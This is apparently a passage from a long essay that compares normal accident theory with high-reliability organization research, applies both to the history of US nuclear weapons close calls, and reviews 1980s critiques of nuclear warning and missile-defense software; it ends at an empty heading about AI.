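The Berkeley researchers thought they had found organizations that could run dangerous technologies without disaster. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes what they saw aboard two U.S. Navy aircraft carriers. They were also studying air traffic control and the management of a California power grid. A carrier's sailors, many of them about 20 years old, launch and land jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and bombs. Almost the entire crew changes about every 40 months, and half of the officers leave each year.

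According to Perrow's argument, this should go badly, but serious accidents were very rare. The theorists who tried to explain this success also included the psychologist Karl Weick and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Scott Sagan, quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations*, summarized their belief that organizations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". The theorists emphasized four conditions.

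The first is that leaders make safety a high priority and everyone else agrees. The carriers' officers treated safety as a fixed limit and looked for more speed and efficiency only within it.

The second condition is redundancy, among people as well as machines. As each aircraft comes in, crews must set the four engines that control the deck cables to match the plane's weight and speed. The crews work in different compartments, and as many as a dozen people may be listening as others repeat the settings aloud. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that experienced listeners hardly followed the words but reacted almost instantly to anything out of place. After 250,000 landings on the carrier *Enterprise*, which required about a million settings, there was no record of an aircraft lost to a wrong setting.

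The third is authority for the people closest to the danger. A warship is formally a strict hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck must stop flight operations on seeing a hazard, without asking first. Officers do not punish a sailor who turns out to be wrong. High-reliability theorists answer Perrow's dilemma with Weick's argument that long training and a shared culture lead people to respond in the same way, so commanders can let them act alone without losing control.

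The fourth is constant learning. Carrier crews had worked out at sea how to handle jets and angled decks, and they turned many of their mistakes into written rules. The researchers called the ship "one gigantic school". They thought the high turnover helped, because newcomers kept questioning routines and experienced sailors had to explain them. Wildavsky defended trial and error more generally, arguing that forbidding every new risk also prevents people from learning from small mistakes. But an organization can't learn by trial and error from accidents it would not survive. Weick proposed that organizations facing such accidents learn from simulations, stories and imagined failures instead.

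The cable settings are strong evidence of reliability, since a million attempts is a large sample. By a statistical rule of thumb, n attempts without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For the *Enterprise*, that means fewer than three lost aircraft per million settings. *Book Review* reports that when the Three Mile Island accident happened, the industry had fewer than 35 reactor-years of experience with reactors of that size. Even if none of those years had included a serious accident, the same rule would only have shown that the rate was below about one per 12 reactor-years. The high-reliability researchers' best evidence was about frequent tasks in which a mistake might destroy one aircraft. Evidence of the same quality is much harder to gather about a meltdown or a nuclear war.

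### Can normal accident theory be refuted?

*Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* (Silvast and Kelman, 2013) gives two reasons for thinking that Perrow's theory cannot be refuted. The first is that no accident-free record can disprove it, because the accident may still be to come. The second is that how an accident is classified depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. At Three Mile Island, for instance, the tag over the warning light came from outside the system if the system is only the reactor and its controls, but it counts as one more interacting failure if the system includes the maintenance crew. Silvast and Kelman still wanted engineers to learn the theory because they thought that, even if it might be a truism, people designing dangerous systems tend to ignore it.

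Experts have disagreed about whether particular disasters meet Perrow's definition of a system accident. In 1987 Rochlin and colleagues wrote that Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, met his criteria. Perrow said that neither was a true system accident, because designers, managers and workers had all made large, avoidable mistakes. He said the same of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that the concepts in Perrow's theory are badly defined, and that the theory covers very few accidents, is wrong in some crucial respects, and is of little use to policymakers.

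Perrow's explanation of why disasters are rare makes his theory even harder to test. He argues that a chemical leak kills thousands of people only if the wind, the time of day, the nearby housing and the lack of warning all combine in the worst way. After Bhopal, the U.S. government counted 17 American releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly if the other conditions had been present. Perrow's explanation is plausible and gives a good reason to take near-misses seriously, but it also means that his theory is consistent with both a disaster and a long period without one.

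Researchers can test the weaker claim that complex and tightly coupled plants have more accidents than others, although confirming it wouldn't show that an accident is inevitable. They would have to score the plants for both properties before looking at the accident records, and include plants that had no accidents. Perrow complained that investigators who find two suspicious conditions at a wrecked plant never ask how many safe plants have the same two. His own evidence came mostly from accidents, so it has the same weakness. He reported that Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker had since found workable measures for the petroleum industry, and that their results supported the theory.

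### Were the high-reliability cases hard enough?

The engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argued that the Berkeley group had studied the wrong systems. Air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into separate sectors and keeping aircraft well apart. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. If these systems are fairly simple and have plenty of slack, their safety supports Perrow's theory.

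They are right about air traffic control. Rochlin and colleagues had themselves noted that civilian controllers stay far from the limits of safety by following fixed rules, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart. Aircraft carriers are a harder case. Dulac and colleagues quoted La Porte and a coauthor as saying that people in such organizations know almost everything technical about their work. But the 1987 report on carriers states that nobody, on or off the ship, could know every task needed to get the planes up and down safely. Both statements can be true if people understand each job well but not how the jobs fit together. That would make a carrier complex in Perrow's sense, though still less tightly coupled than a reactor, because a pilot can circle and try the landing again, but nobody can switch off the heat left in a reactor core.

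The Berkeley researchers' own observations suggest that the carriers' safety depended heavily on favorable conditions. When the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's training to save money, the researchers saw that the risks were higher. They also thought that a demanding exercise might have contributed to the *Enterprise* running aground off San Diego. (Dulac and colleagues cite this grounding as a sign of the stress of combat, which it can't have been.) The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter, APSF (2003), described how the crew of the submarine USS *Greeneville* went from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". The crew failed to challenge their captain, and the submarine hit a Japanese fishing boat.

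*Organizing for Reliability*, a later book, adds that the original studies covered only parts of larger organizations, which were not necessarily typical of the whole. Flight operations, for example, are essential to a carrier's missions, but the crew has other complex tasks, such as navigation and weapons handling.

Dulac and colleagues also doubted that the four conditions would help in other organizations. Putting safety first is easy when the whole purpose of an exercise is to launch and land aircraft safely. NASA had to launch shuttles, and before the *Columbia* disaster it gave shuttle employees screensavers counting down to a deadline for the space station. The sailor on deck has real authority, but only to stop things. In most organizations, people also make decisions that start things, and these decisions can combine to cause accidents. Before the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge in Belgium,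 the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo and the timetable each made choices without knowing how those choices affected the other areas.

The criticism is a fair warning against copying the Navy, but the practices may still be useful elsewhere. A rule that lets anyone stop dangerous work, for example, could also help a chemical plant or a hospital. No one had yet tested either theory on a system that was plainly dangerous, complex and tightly coupled but had a long record without catastrophe. The American nuclear arsenal was such a system, and Sagan used its records to test both theories.

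### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

Dulac and colleagues thought that Perrow and the high-reliability theorists both wrongly assumed that accidents begin when something fails. In engineering, a part is reliable if it meets its specification for the required time under the stated conditions. Safety is a property of the whole system, so a system can be unsafe even if every part is reliable.

Their best example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. As it descended, its legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal. The programmers had been told that this signal would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut off the engines too early. The craft crashed even though the legs worked and the software did what its programmers intended. Redundancy could not have helped, because a second copy of the same software would also have shut off the engines.

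Reliability and safety can also conflict. At Three Mile Island, the operators followed their training and made the accident worse. Operators elsewhere have prevented disasters by breaking the rules. High-reliability theorists praised such rule-breakers as reliable, but Dulac and colleagues classed them as unreliable and safe. A manager who rewards only people who follow procedure will discourage the rule-breaking that sometimes prevents a disaster.

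Leveson's alternative is a method called STAMP. The analyst states the safety constraints, the conditions that must always hold, and then asks who or what was supposed to enforce each one and why they did not, rather than looking for a chain of failures. For the lander, one constraint was that the engines must keep running until the craft is on the ground. The method can also be applied to Three Mile Island, where one constraint was that water must cover the core. The operators were supposed to enforce this, but they had no instrument that measured the water level and they misunderstood what was happening inside. This explanation leads to a remedy, an instrument that shows the water level, without blaming anyone for breaking a rule.

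The method is easier to apply after an accident than before one. Once analysts know how an accident happened, they can always name a constraint that somebody failed to enforce. Perrow's point was that in complex systems, people often can't think of the constraint beforehand. Dulac and colleagues agreed that nobody can predict every accident, but replied that designers don't have to. A ship's designer can provide lifeboats without knowing what will sink the ship. This works for hazards that people can name, such as sinking or an uncovered reactor core, even when they can't list all the causes.

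Dulac and colleagues also accused Perrow, unfairly, of considering no engineering remedy except redundancy. He recommended simpler and more loosely coupled designs, as they did. They disagreed about how often society would accept the drawbacks of such designs. Dulac and colleagues believed that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Perrow observed that American utilities had chosen large, efficient reactors over more forgiving ones, and he expected such choices to continue. Nuclear warning involved the same choice. Engineers cannot lengthen a missile's flight, but policy also affects how tightly an alarm is coupled to a launch. Odom was proposing to loosen this coupling, in Perrow's terms, when he asked for forces that could absorb an attack and respond later.

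## What did the archives show about nuclear weapons safety?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan of Stanford University tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear forces. Their safety record looked excellent. In almost half a century, no American weapon had caused an accidental nuclear explosion and no false alarm had started a war. Sagan had worked for the nuclear division of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the mid-1980s, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). He searched formerly classified files for the events behind this record.

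### Choosing a hard case

Perrow's theory seemed likely to fail in the case of nuclear weapons, so any evidence for it there is stronger. Nuclear commanders had generous budgets and disciplined crews, and would probably have died in any war they started by mistake. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a published debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, Sagan called the United States a "tough test" because its military was highly professional and under strong civilian control. If safety problems were serious there, he expected them to be worse in other countries.

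The lack of a catastrophe was consistent with both theories, since high-reliability theorists expect none and Perrow expected them to be rare. The theorists differ more clearly about what happens inside an organization, especially after something goes wrong.

| | High-reliability theorists expect | Perrow and Sagan expect |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | Extra people and devices catch failures | Some backups interact with other parts and cause failures |
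| Mistakes | Managers find the cause and fix it | People hide mistakes or blame an operator, and similar mistakes recur |
| Culture | Training and discipline make behavior reliable | Loyalty leads people to protect the organization's reputation |
| Goals | Leaders put safety first | Safety competes with output, budgets and careers |

The last row is mostly Sagan's addition. Perrow had explained accidents mainly by how a system's parts fit together. Sagan thought this left out politics, which could explain why people build such dangerous systems and why they learn so little from their mistakes.

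He compared the two sets of expectations with the records of the Cuban missile crisis, NORAD's warning system and a bomber crash in Greenland. According to Purcell's review, also called *The Limits of Safety*, he then used later events, such as the American nuclear alert of October 1973, to check whether commanders had learned anything.

### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries were close to war for almost two weeks. A report from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) describes President John F. Kennedy as often "only dimly aware" of events outside Washington during the crisis, which American universities have traditionally taught as an example of excellent management. Most of Sagan's evidence concerns events outside Washington.

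The Strategic Air Command had ten long-range missiles for test flights at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Early in the Cuban missile crisis, it secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of them. At 4 a.m. on October 26, it launched the tenth over the Pacific because the flight had been scheduled before the crisis. Kennedy's advisers did not know about the launch, according to a passage of Sagan's book quoted in Michael Krepon's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). Soviet intelligence might have learned of the warheads and then mistaken the test for an attack. Krepon pointed out that Moscow fortunately had no warning satellite in orbit in 1962.

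At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers seriously violated the safety rules by rigging their new Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately and on their own authority. Investigators looked into it after the crisis, but somebody altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.

On October 28, NORAD received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape that simulated such an attack, and a satellite had come into view at about the same time. Officers discovered the mistake only when the expected explosion did not occur.

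In another incident, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on a fence for an intruder and shot at it. This set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, the one for the start of a war. Pilots were hurrying to their planes when someone drove onto the runway to stop them. They flew fighters meant for shooting down bombers, so Purcell's joke that the bear nearly caused a nuclear strike on Cuba is an exaggeration. Meanwhile, nobody had thought to cancel the U-2 spy plane flights that collected samples from Soviet nuclear tests. One of the planes strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it.

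The Vandenberg launch and the stray U-2 were probably the most dangerous of these incidents, because the outcome depended on how Soviet officers would interpret them, which no American safeguard could control. The Malmstrom officers had removed a barrier to unauthorized launch, but there is no sign that any of them wanted to fire. The Tampa warning concerned only one missile, which would have been an unlikely way to begin a nuclear war.

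Sagan's stronger evidence against the high-reliability theorists is that commanders did not change the relevant procedures after the incidents at Vandenberg, Malmstrom and NORAD, and repeated many of the same risky operations in the alert of 1973. The clearest example came seventeen years after the Tampa warning, when a test tape again put a simulated attack on NORAD's live screens.

The crisis also provided evidence for the other side. Around that time, the United States kept armed bombers in the air around the clock, and these airborne alert flights covered some 20 million miles without a reported accident. Like the carriers' landings, the flights were frequent and well practiced. The trouble in October 1962 came mostly from combinations of events that nobody had practiced, such as a routine test in the middle of a nuclear alert.

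### The bomber over Thule

The case that fits Perrow's theory best began as an attempt to prevent a false alarm. SAC planned to launch its bombers if the radar at Thule or a similar one warned of an attack. But if the line from Thule went dead, officers would not know whether the equipment had failed or a Soviet warhead had destroyed the base. NORAD therefore installed "bomb alarms" there, sensors that would report a nuclear explosion. SAC wanted more certainty and a source of warning that it controlled itself, so it kept a B-52 circling over the base to see whether an attack had begun. These planes were part of the airborne alert force and carried hydrogen bombs.

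In January 1968, after a fire in the cabin, one of them crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and spread plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been one, officers at SAC might have seen the radar link go dead, received a report of a nuclear explosion from the bomb alarm, and been unable to reach the plane by radio. These signals were supposed to be checks on one another, but a single crash would have made all of them point to a Soviet attack. Sagan found that nobody at SAC headquarters or in the Pentagon had imagined this possibility.

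Safeguards made the danger smaller than it may appear. Engineers had designed the bombs so that a crash should not cause a nuclear explosion, and *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a fact sheet on such incidents, acknowledges that at least some of the safety systems worked in every bomber accident. The radars in Alaska and Britain would also have kept operating and shown no missiles, but officers with only minutes to decide might have given more weight to an apparent nuclear explosion.

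There had been warnings about armed flights before the Thule crash. Arms Control Wonk's *Ghosts in the Machine* (2013) lists a B-52 that broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and another that collided with a tanker plane off Spain in 1966. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had predicted such contamination before bombs with permanently installed nuclear cores entered service, according to documents in the National Security Archive. The United States ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash, seven years after Goldsboro, but SAC kept plans to fly armed bombers over Thule in a future crisis.

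### Can a safeguard cause an accident?

Sagan used Thule to support Perrow's point that an extra safeguard can interact with the rest of a system in ways nobody has noticed. But the Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* describes an earlier night when the bomber circling near Thule was useful. When the lines between SAC and NORAD failed, SAC alerted its bases across the United States, and B-52 crews started their engines. Officers then reached the bomber by radio, and its crew contacted the radar stations and reported that there had been no attack.

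The lines that failed that night were themselves redundant, but the telephone and telegraph routes all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Another backup saved the situation. To judge whether the flights were worth the risk, SAC would have had to weigh false alarms like this one against the chance of a crash that looked like an attack, which it could not do because nobody there had thought of such a crash.

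Sagan argues that organizations keep adding safeguards, even though some do harm, because leaders need to be seen doing something after an accident. A new safeguard also often brings one part of the organization more money or independence. SAC's wish for its own source of warning is an example.

Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) extended the argument to people, in response to proposals to add guards at nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. Extra guards can add a common-mode failure, for instance if one of them is working with thieves. Guards may also do less because they count on each other, which Sagan called social shirking.

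A hypothetical example, which is not Sagan's, shows how shirking could make inspection less reliable. Suppose that one careful inspector misses 1 mistake in 20. Two equally careful inspectors working independently would both miss only 1 in 400. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and misses 1 in 4, both will miss 1 in 16, which is more than one careful inspector would miss alone.

Something similar happened in August 2007, when a B-52 carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake. In *On the Brink*, a review of a book on nuclear accidents in The American Scholar, Sagan wrote that nobody checked the missiles because everyone assumed somebody else would. The plane sat on runways for more than 24 hours without the usual armed guards. In an emergency, the pilots would not have followed the procedures for nuclear weapons, because they did not know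 they were carrying any.

Sagan's third concern was overcompensation, which means taking more risks because a safeguard makes people feel secure. He wrote in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, for example, that helping new nuclear states make their weapons safer could backfire if their leaders concluded that they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert.

Engineers and security experts responded to Sagan's argument in different ways. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system as the number of guards grew, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that such effects are possible, but not how common they are at real sites. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards affect each other's performance and thought the problem arose in almost any system with safety-critical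 staff. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) thought redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security and preferred a risk-based analysis. Such an analysis could include the effects Sagan described only if someone had measured them.

### Why lessons were lost

Sagan thought the military learned little from its close calls partly because their meaning was ambiguous. After the Tampa warning, an officer could reasonably conclude either that the system had nearly failed or that it had worked, since nobody fired. Brown took a similarly reassuring view of the 1979 alarm in his report to President Carter. NORAD got its separate test facility, which addressed the fault behind that alarm, but the next false warnings came from a different weakness, test messages that looked like real ones.

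NORAD responded better in 1980, when engineers redesigned the messages, and high-reliability theorists can fairly call this learning. Sagan's theory explains why such ordinary repairs came only after several public failures.

Career interests made matters worse. Leaders can escape responsibility for an accident by blaming an operator, and firing one person usually costs less than changing a dangerous procedure. Operators know this, so they have good reason not to report their mistakes.

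The Air Force blamed a mechanic killed in an accident at a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980. A 21-year-old repairman had dropped a socket from a wrench, and it fell about 70 feet and pierced the missile, which began to leak fuel. Officers at SAC headquarters overruled the local commander's plan to open the silo and let the vapor out, then sent in two mechanics, Jeff Kennedy and David Livingston. A spark from a fan that Livingston had switched on ignited the vapor. The explosion killed him and threw the nine-megaton warhead 200 yards from the silo. The Air Force soon maintained that Livingston had acted without orders, which Kennedy strongly disputed.

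The secretary of the Air Force told the press that the Titan was "a perfectly safe system to operate". Statements like this present an accident as evidence of safety, and officials who make them in public then find it awkward to ask for large changes.

Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear policy expert, expected the same search for culprits after the 2007 flight. In Arms Control Wonk's *Org Theory and the Barksdale Bombs* (2007), he compared punishing individuals for an organizational problem to screaming at someone who is sick. He suggested looking instead at recent changes in routine, such as the program to retire 400 of these missiles.

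Secrecy can prevent learning even when nobody is trying to avoid blame. Few people knew about the warheads at Vandenberg, so few could have noticed that a test launch was a bad idea. At Malmstrom, secrecy and self-protection kept an accurate report from reaching the senior commanders who could have changed the system.

Sagan acknowledged that the military did learn some things. After Damascus and other accidents, it adopted explosives that are harder to set off by accident and a device called a strong link and weak link. The strong link keeps the firing circuit disconnected until it receives a particular signal, and the weak link is built to fail early in a fire, which disables the bomb. But the engineers at Sandia National Laboratory who developed these devices had to overcome opposition from senior Air Force officials who feared a loss of readiness. Civilians had also been the ones to end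 airborne alert. In both cases the pressure came from outside the command that flew the planes and ran the missiles, which fits Sagan's view that safety depends partly on who has the power to insist on it.

### The dispute over Sagan's findings

The sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed Sagan's book in *Drs. Pangloss and Strangelove Meet Organizational Theory* (1993). In a passage that Sagan's publisher quotes, Clarke wrote that the book's stories "drive a wooden stake through the heart of rational choice nuclear deterrence theory".

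Deterrence theorists such as Waltz argue that leaders will avoid nuclear war because its consequences would be so severe. Sagan's files don't contradict this, since they show no leader who wanted a nuclear war. His evidence is stronger against Waltz's narrower claim that countries will take good care of their weapons because they have "every incentive" to do so. The United States had every incentive to prevent unauthorized launches, but the officers at Malmstrom had other priorities.

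Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, answered Sagan in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994). He objected that Sagan had turned a description of how a few organizations work into a theory that good management can prevent accidents. The Berkeley group had tried to explain unusually good performance and had never offered a guarantee. Sagan's summary was more careful than this complaint implies. In a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations*, he said only that the group believed organizations can be "significantly more rational and effective" than individuals.

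La Porte was right that a close call does not refute a claim about usual performance. But if the Berkeley findings describe only certain organizations, they offer little assurance about any other, including a nuclear command. Bourrier (1996), in *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, found that even two plants in the same industry used quite different strategies to pursue reliability.

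Sagan replied in *Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability* (1994) that theorists should pay more attention to interests and power. On this view, they have to list the practices of safe organizations and also explain why leaders would adopt them when safety conflicts with readiness or promotion.

Others tried to bring the two sides together. In *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability*, Rijpma (1997) examined how each safety practice affects complexity and coupling, and found that the theories sometimes conflict and sometimes lead to the same conclusion. In *Debates and politics in safety science*, Haavik (2021) observed that the core arguments in such debates had hardly changed.

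Defenders of the American record can also object that a close call is, by definition, an accident that something stopped, so a long list of close calls may show that the defenses are good. That depends on how much protection was left each time. Suppose there were ten false alarms, each with two safeguards left, and each safeguard fails one time in ten. If the safeguards are independent, the expected number of disasters is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1. If a crisis can weaken both at once, so that the second fails half the time when the first has failed, the expected number is 10 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5. The risk is five times as high, but a historian would probably find about the same number of close calls.

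Some critics accept Sagan's account of the incidents but reject his remedies. Sagan recommended small arsenals, warheads stored apart from missiles and under civilian control, and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He also advised modernizing existing arsenals to make them safer. Craig argues in *Testing Organisation Man* that this modernization may increase the danger of nuclear war, because it shows that the nuclear powers intend to keep their weapons, which makes it harder to persuade other countries to do without them.

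Researchers could learn more by asking what kept each incident from escalating and whether that safeguard was designed to do so. In 1962, the Tampa warning ended because nothing exploded, and the Vandenberg launch caused no alarm partly because there was no Soviet satellite to see it. In 1979 and 1980, officers rejected the false warnings by checking sensor data that the system was designed to give them. This suggests that the warning system had improved, as high-reliability theorists would expect. But the comparison covers only a few incidents, and the later ones did not happen in a crisis.

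A fairer test of learning would start with a complete list of known faults and count how many recurred after someone tried to fix them. Sagan went looking for close calls, so his cases can show that some lessons were lost, but not what share. The files have the opposite bias, because they omit incidents that people successfully concealed. Soviet records would be especially valuable, since Soviet commanders faced similar time pressure in a very different organization. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation assumes in its list of mishaps that there were "no doubt" as many on the Soviet side, but this is a guess without those records.

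## Why did computer scientists distrust nuclear warning and missile-defense software?

In the mid-1980s, several computer scientists worried that a warning computer might do exactly what its programmers had planned and still report an attack that was not happening. In their favorite example, from 1960, a radar with no broken parts reported the rising moon as missiles. Most of the incidents in Sagan's files, by contrast, began when a person or a piece of equipment did something that nobody had planned.

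Computer scientists also worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a proposed network of sensors and weapons that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The Department of Defense began work on SDI, which critics called Star Wars, after President Reagan asked scientists in March 1983 to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". According to Borning, the first interceptions would have to come within about 90 seconds of a detected launch, leaving national leaders practically no time to make decisions. A study for the department estimated that the software would need 6 to 10 million lines of code, and Borning expected it to be the most complex ever built.

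### What a proof of correctness proves

Some computer scientists hoped to make such software safe through program verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what it should. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith explained to a physicians' conference on accidental nuclear war why verification would not be enough.

Smith begins his argument with the model that designers choose before writing a program, which includes only some features of the world. Many traffic lights depend on a model in which every vehicle contains enough metal to trigger a detector under the road and crosses the junction within a certain time. Bicycles often contain too little iron, and Smith once saw a tractor only halfway across when the cross traffic got a green light. Designers have to leave things out because nobody can compute with a complete description of the world, but the lights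 still control the vehicles that the designers left out.

Designers then write a specification and a program, both in terms of the model. The specification describes what the system should do, such as deliver milk once to every store by the shortest route. The program gives the steps, such as driving four blocks north and turning right. A proof of correctness shows that a computer following the program will meet the specification in every situation the model allows. Smith pointed out that such a proof shows only that two descriptions agree. He wanted his colleagues to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

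Even a very short specification can miss what its author wanted. Smith imagined asking for a program that takes a number C and finds two numbers, A and B, such that

A × B = C.

Given 14, the specification's author expects 2 and 7. A program that always answers 1 and C provably meets the specification, but it is useless. If the author rules out 1, the program can still answer −1 and −14. Going one step further than Smith, the author could require whole numbers greater than 1. That excludes the useless answers, but then no program can meet the specification for 13, which is prime, so the author also has to decide what should happen with primes.

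The false alarm caused by the moon was the same kind of problem on a larger scale. Suppose the radar's designers had modeled the sky as containing only missiles, aircraft and satellites. They could have proved that the software handled every combination of these objects correctly, and the moon would still have set off the alarm. Smith knew of no theory, in logic or any other field, that could show whether a model matched the world in the ways that mattered.

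Smith argued that more care from the designers would not have been enough, using the example of a company that orders refrigerators from an outside supplier. The contract might set a temperature of 3 to 6 degrees Celsius, a limit of 200 watts and a maximum price. It probably wouldn't forbid a refrigerator that flings objects across the room when someone opens the door. A good refrigerator might also fail to meet the terms because a customer had put a working toaster inside it. People fill such gaps in contracts with common sense, which the computer programs of 1985 did not have.

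It can also be unclear whose intentions the specification should express. Smith described a chain that starts with a public that wants peace and a president who thinks peace requires a strong defense. It ends with a technician who must write a program that responds to the difference between two and four volts on a certain wire. Even if the technician's program is perfect, someone several steps up the chain may have made a mistake.

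Smith's argument shows that no proof can guarantee safety, but not how often a model will be wrong in a way that matters. Engineers routinely build reliable things from incomplete models. Smith recognized this, writing that people usually accept a program because it has worked well for a long time where they use it, and that a proof is at best extra insurance. That raised the question of whether nuclear software could ever have such a record.

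### Why experience could not fill the gap

The computer scientist Alan Borning called specification the major long-term barrier to building reliable complex systems. Logicians may be able to prove that a specification contains no contradictions, or that it prescribes an action for every input on a list, but they can't prove that the list includes everything that will happen. The Gemini V spacecraft, for example, came down 100 miles from its target because a programmer had ignored the earth's motion around the sun.

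People usually discover mistakes of this sort by using a system. The moon exposed the gap in the Thule radar's specification soon after the radar entered service, while engineers could still fix it. But nuclear command systems also have to work in a crisis, and as far as the public knew, the American and Soviet systems had never operated with both sides on high alert. The only complete test would have been a series of severe crises, which Borning called unacceptably dangerous. Under the rule of thumb applied earlier to aircraft carriers, the two countries would need about 300 crises without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 crisis in 100.

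Exercises and simulations can find some faults, but designers test only for the circumstances they have thought of. Smith likewise argued that programmers build a simulation from a model of the world, so running it cannot reveal what the model leaves out.

New weapons would also keep changing what the software had to do, and changes cause errors. Borning cited an estimate that a correction to a program has a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing a new fault. One such correction delayed the first launch of the space shuttle, which had four computers running identical software and a fifth running a different program as a backup. Programmers fixing an earlier timing fault had created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would fail to synchronize at startup. The new fault could exist only because the shuttle had several computers to synchronize, so it also supports Perrow's complaint that backups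 create new ways to fail.

Henry Thompson, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, written with a group called Computing and Social Responsibility, turned these worries into a test for when automation is unsafe. He argued that people should not rely on automatic decisions if the possible situations are too varied and context-dependent to list in advance and if nobody can correct the mistakes through ordinary use and repair. Both conditions must hold. If a billing program sends a customer a demand for £0.00 because its designers forgot about people who had used nothing that month, the company can apologize and add a rule. A mistaken missile launch might leave nobody alive to correct the software.

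Thompson's example of an unforeseen situation was the 1965 New York blackout. In his account, the computers controlling the power grid all worked as specified, but the specification did not cover the combination of generator problems that occurred. The computers applied the wrong rules, which caused further problems that nobody had anticipated either.

He concluded that reliable automatic launch-on-warning was impossible, "not in five years, not ever". His argument doesn't support a conclusion that strong. A system designed around an incomplete list of situations can't be infallible, but people aren't infallible either. Smith was more careful. He thought that giving a person a few seconds to decide whether to destroy Europe should worry us for much the same reasons as giving the decision to a machine, since people also reason from partial models. He suggested negotiating treaties that would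 slow the weapons down. The case for human control depends on evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 provide some evidence of this, but only for officers who had several minutes and could look at the sensor data themselves.

### Parnas and the missile shield

David Parnas made the most detailed case against SDI's software in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He was a software engineer who had worked on programs for military aircraft and had no general objection to defense research. He had served on the panel advising SDI on computing for "battle management", the software that would track the missiles and assign weapons to them. On June 28, 1985, he resigned and submitted eight short essays explaining why nobody would be able to trust that software.

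Parnas first explained why software in general is less reliable than other engineering products. In an ordinary electrical circuit, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so an engineer who has tested a few cases can trust the ones in between. That doesn't work for software, because changing a single digit can send a program down a different path. Testing every case is usually impractical. For example, a program that only reads two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion (this example is not from Parnas). At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take nearly 600 years.

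Programmers get around this by trial and error. They release a program once they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy their managers, then correct it as users discover more. Military programmers did the same. Some flew to Navy ships by helicopter to change the software, and others left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. Parnas thought software became reliable only through such corrections.

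He then listed six features of the missile-defense software that would make this impossible or add to the difficulty.

| Feature | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Nobody would know exactly how enemy missiles and decoys behaved until the battle | Programmers would have to build in assumptions that the enemy could overturn on the day |
| An attack would knock out parts of the computer network, and nobody could predict which | Software tolerates damage well only when designers can foresee the likely failures |
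| Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions | Even military aircraft software still showed faults in battle after extensive flight tests |
| The whole war would last 30 to 90 minutes | Programmers would have no chance to correct the software during its use |
| The calculations had strict deadlines, but their number depended on the attack | Nobody could work out the worst case in advance and confirm that the computers would keep up |
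| The system would join many sensors and weapons, each with its own changing software | Every change could upset other parts of the largest software project ever attempted |

Better technology might reduce some of these difficulties. Faster computers, for example, would help the software meet its deadlines, and better tools would help programmers manage its size. But no improvement in computing could provide a realistic test or prevent the Soviet Union from redesigning its decoys.

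Parnas had spent years trying to improve how programmers work. In 1977 the Navy asked him to build a second version of one of its programs using the methods academics recommended. The project was supposed to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. It showed that the methods reduced errors without eliminating them. It also showed that they worked best for people who had built something similar before, and nobody had built anything similar to SDI.

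Parnas also had little faith in verification. The programs whose proofs he had seen were all well under 500 lines long and did tidy mathematical tasks. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on very unrealistic assumptions. A proof also needs a specification, and nobody knew enough about a future Soviet attack to write one for SDI, so Parnas did not know what a proof of its software would mean.

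### What the critics thought of AI

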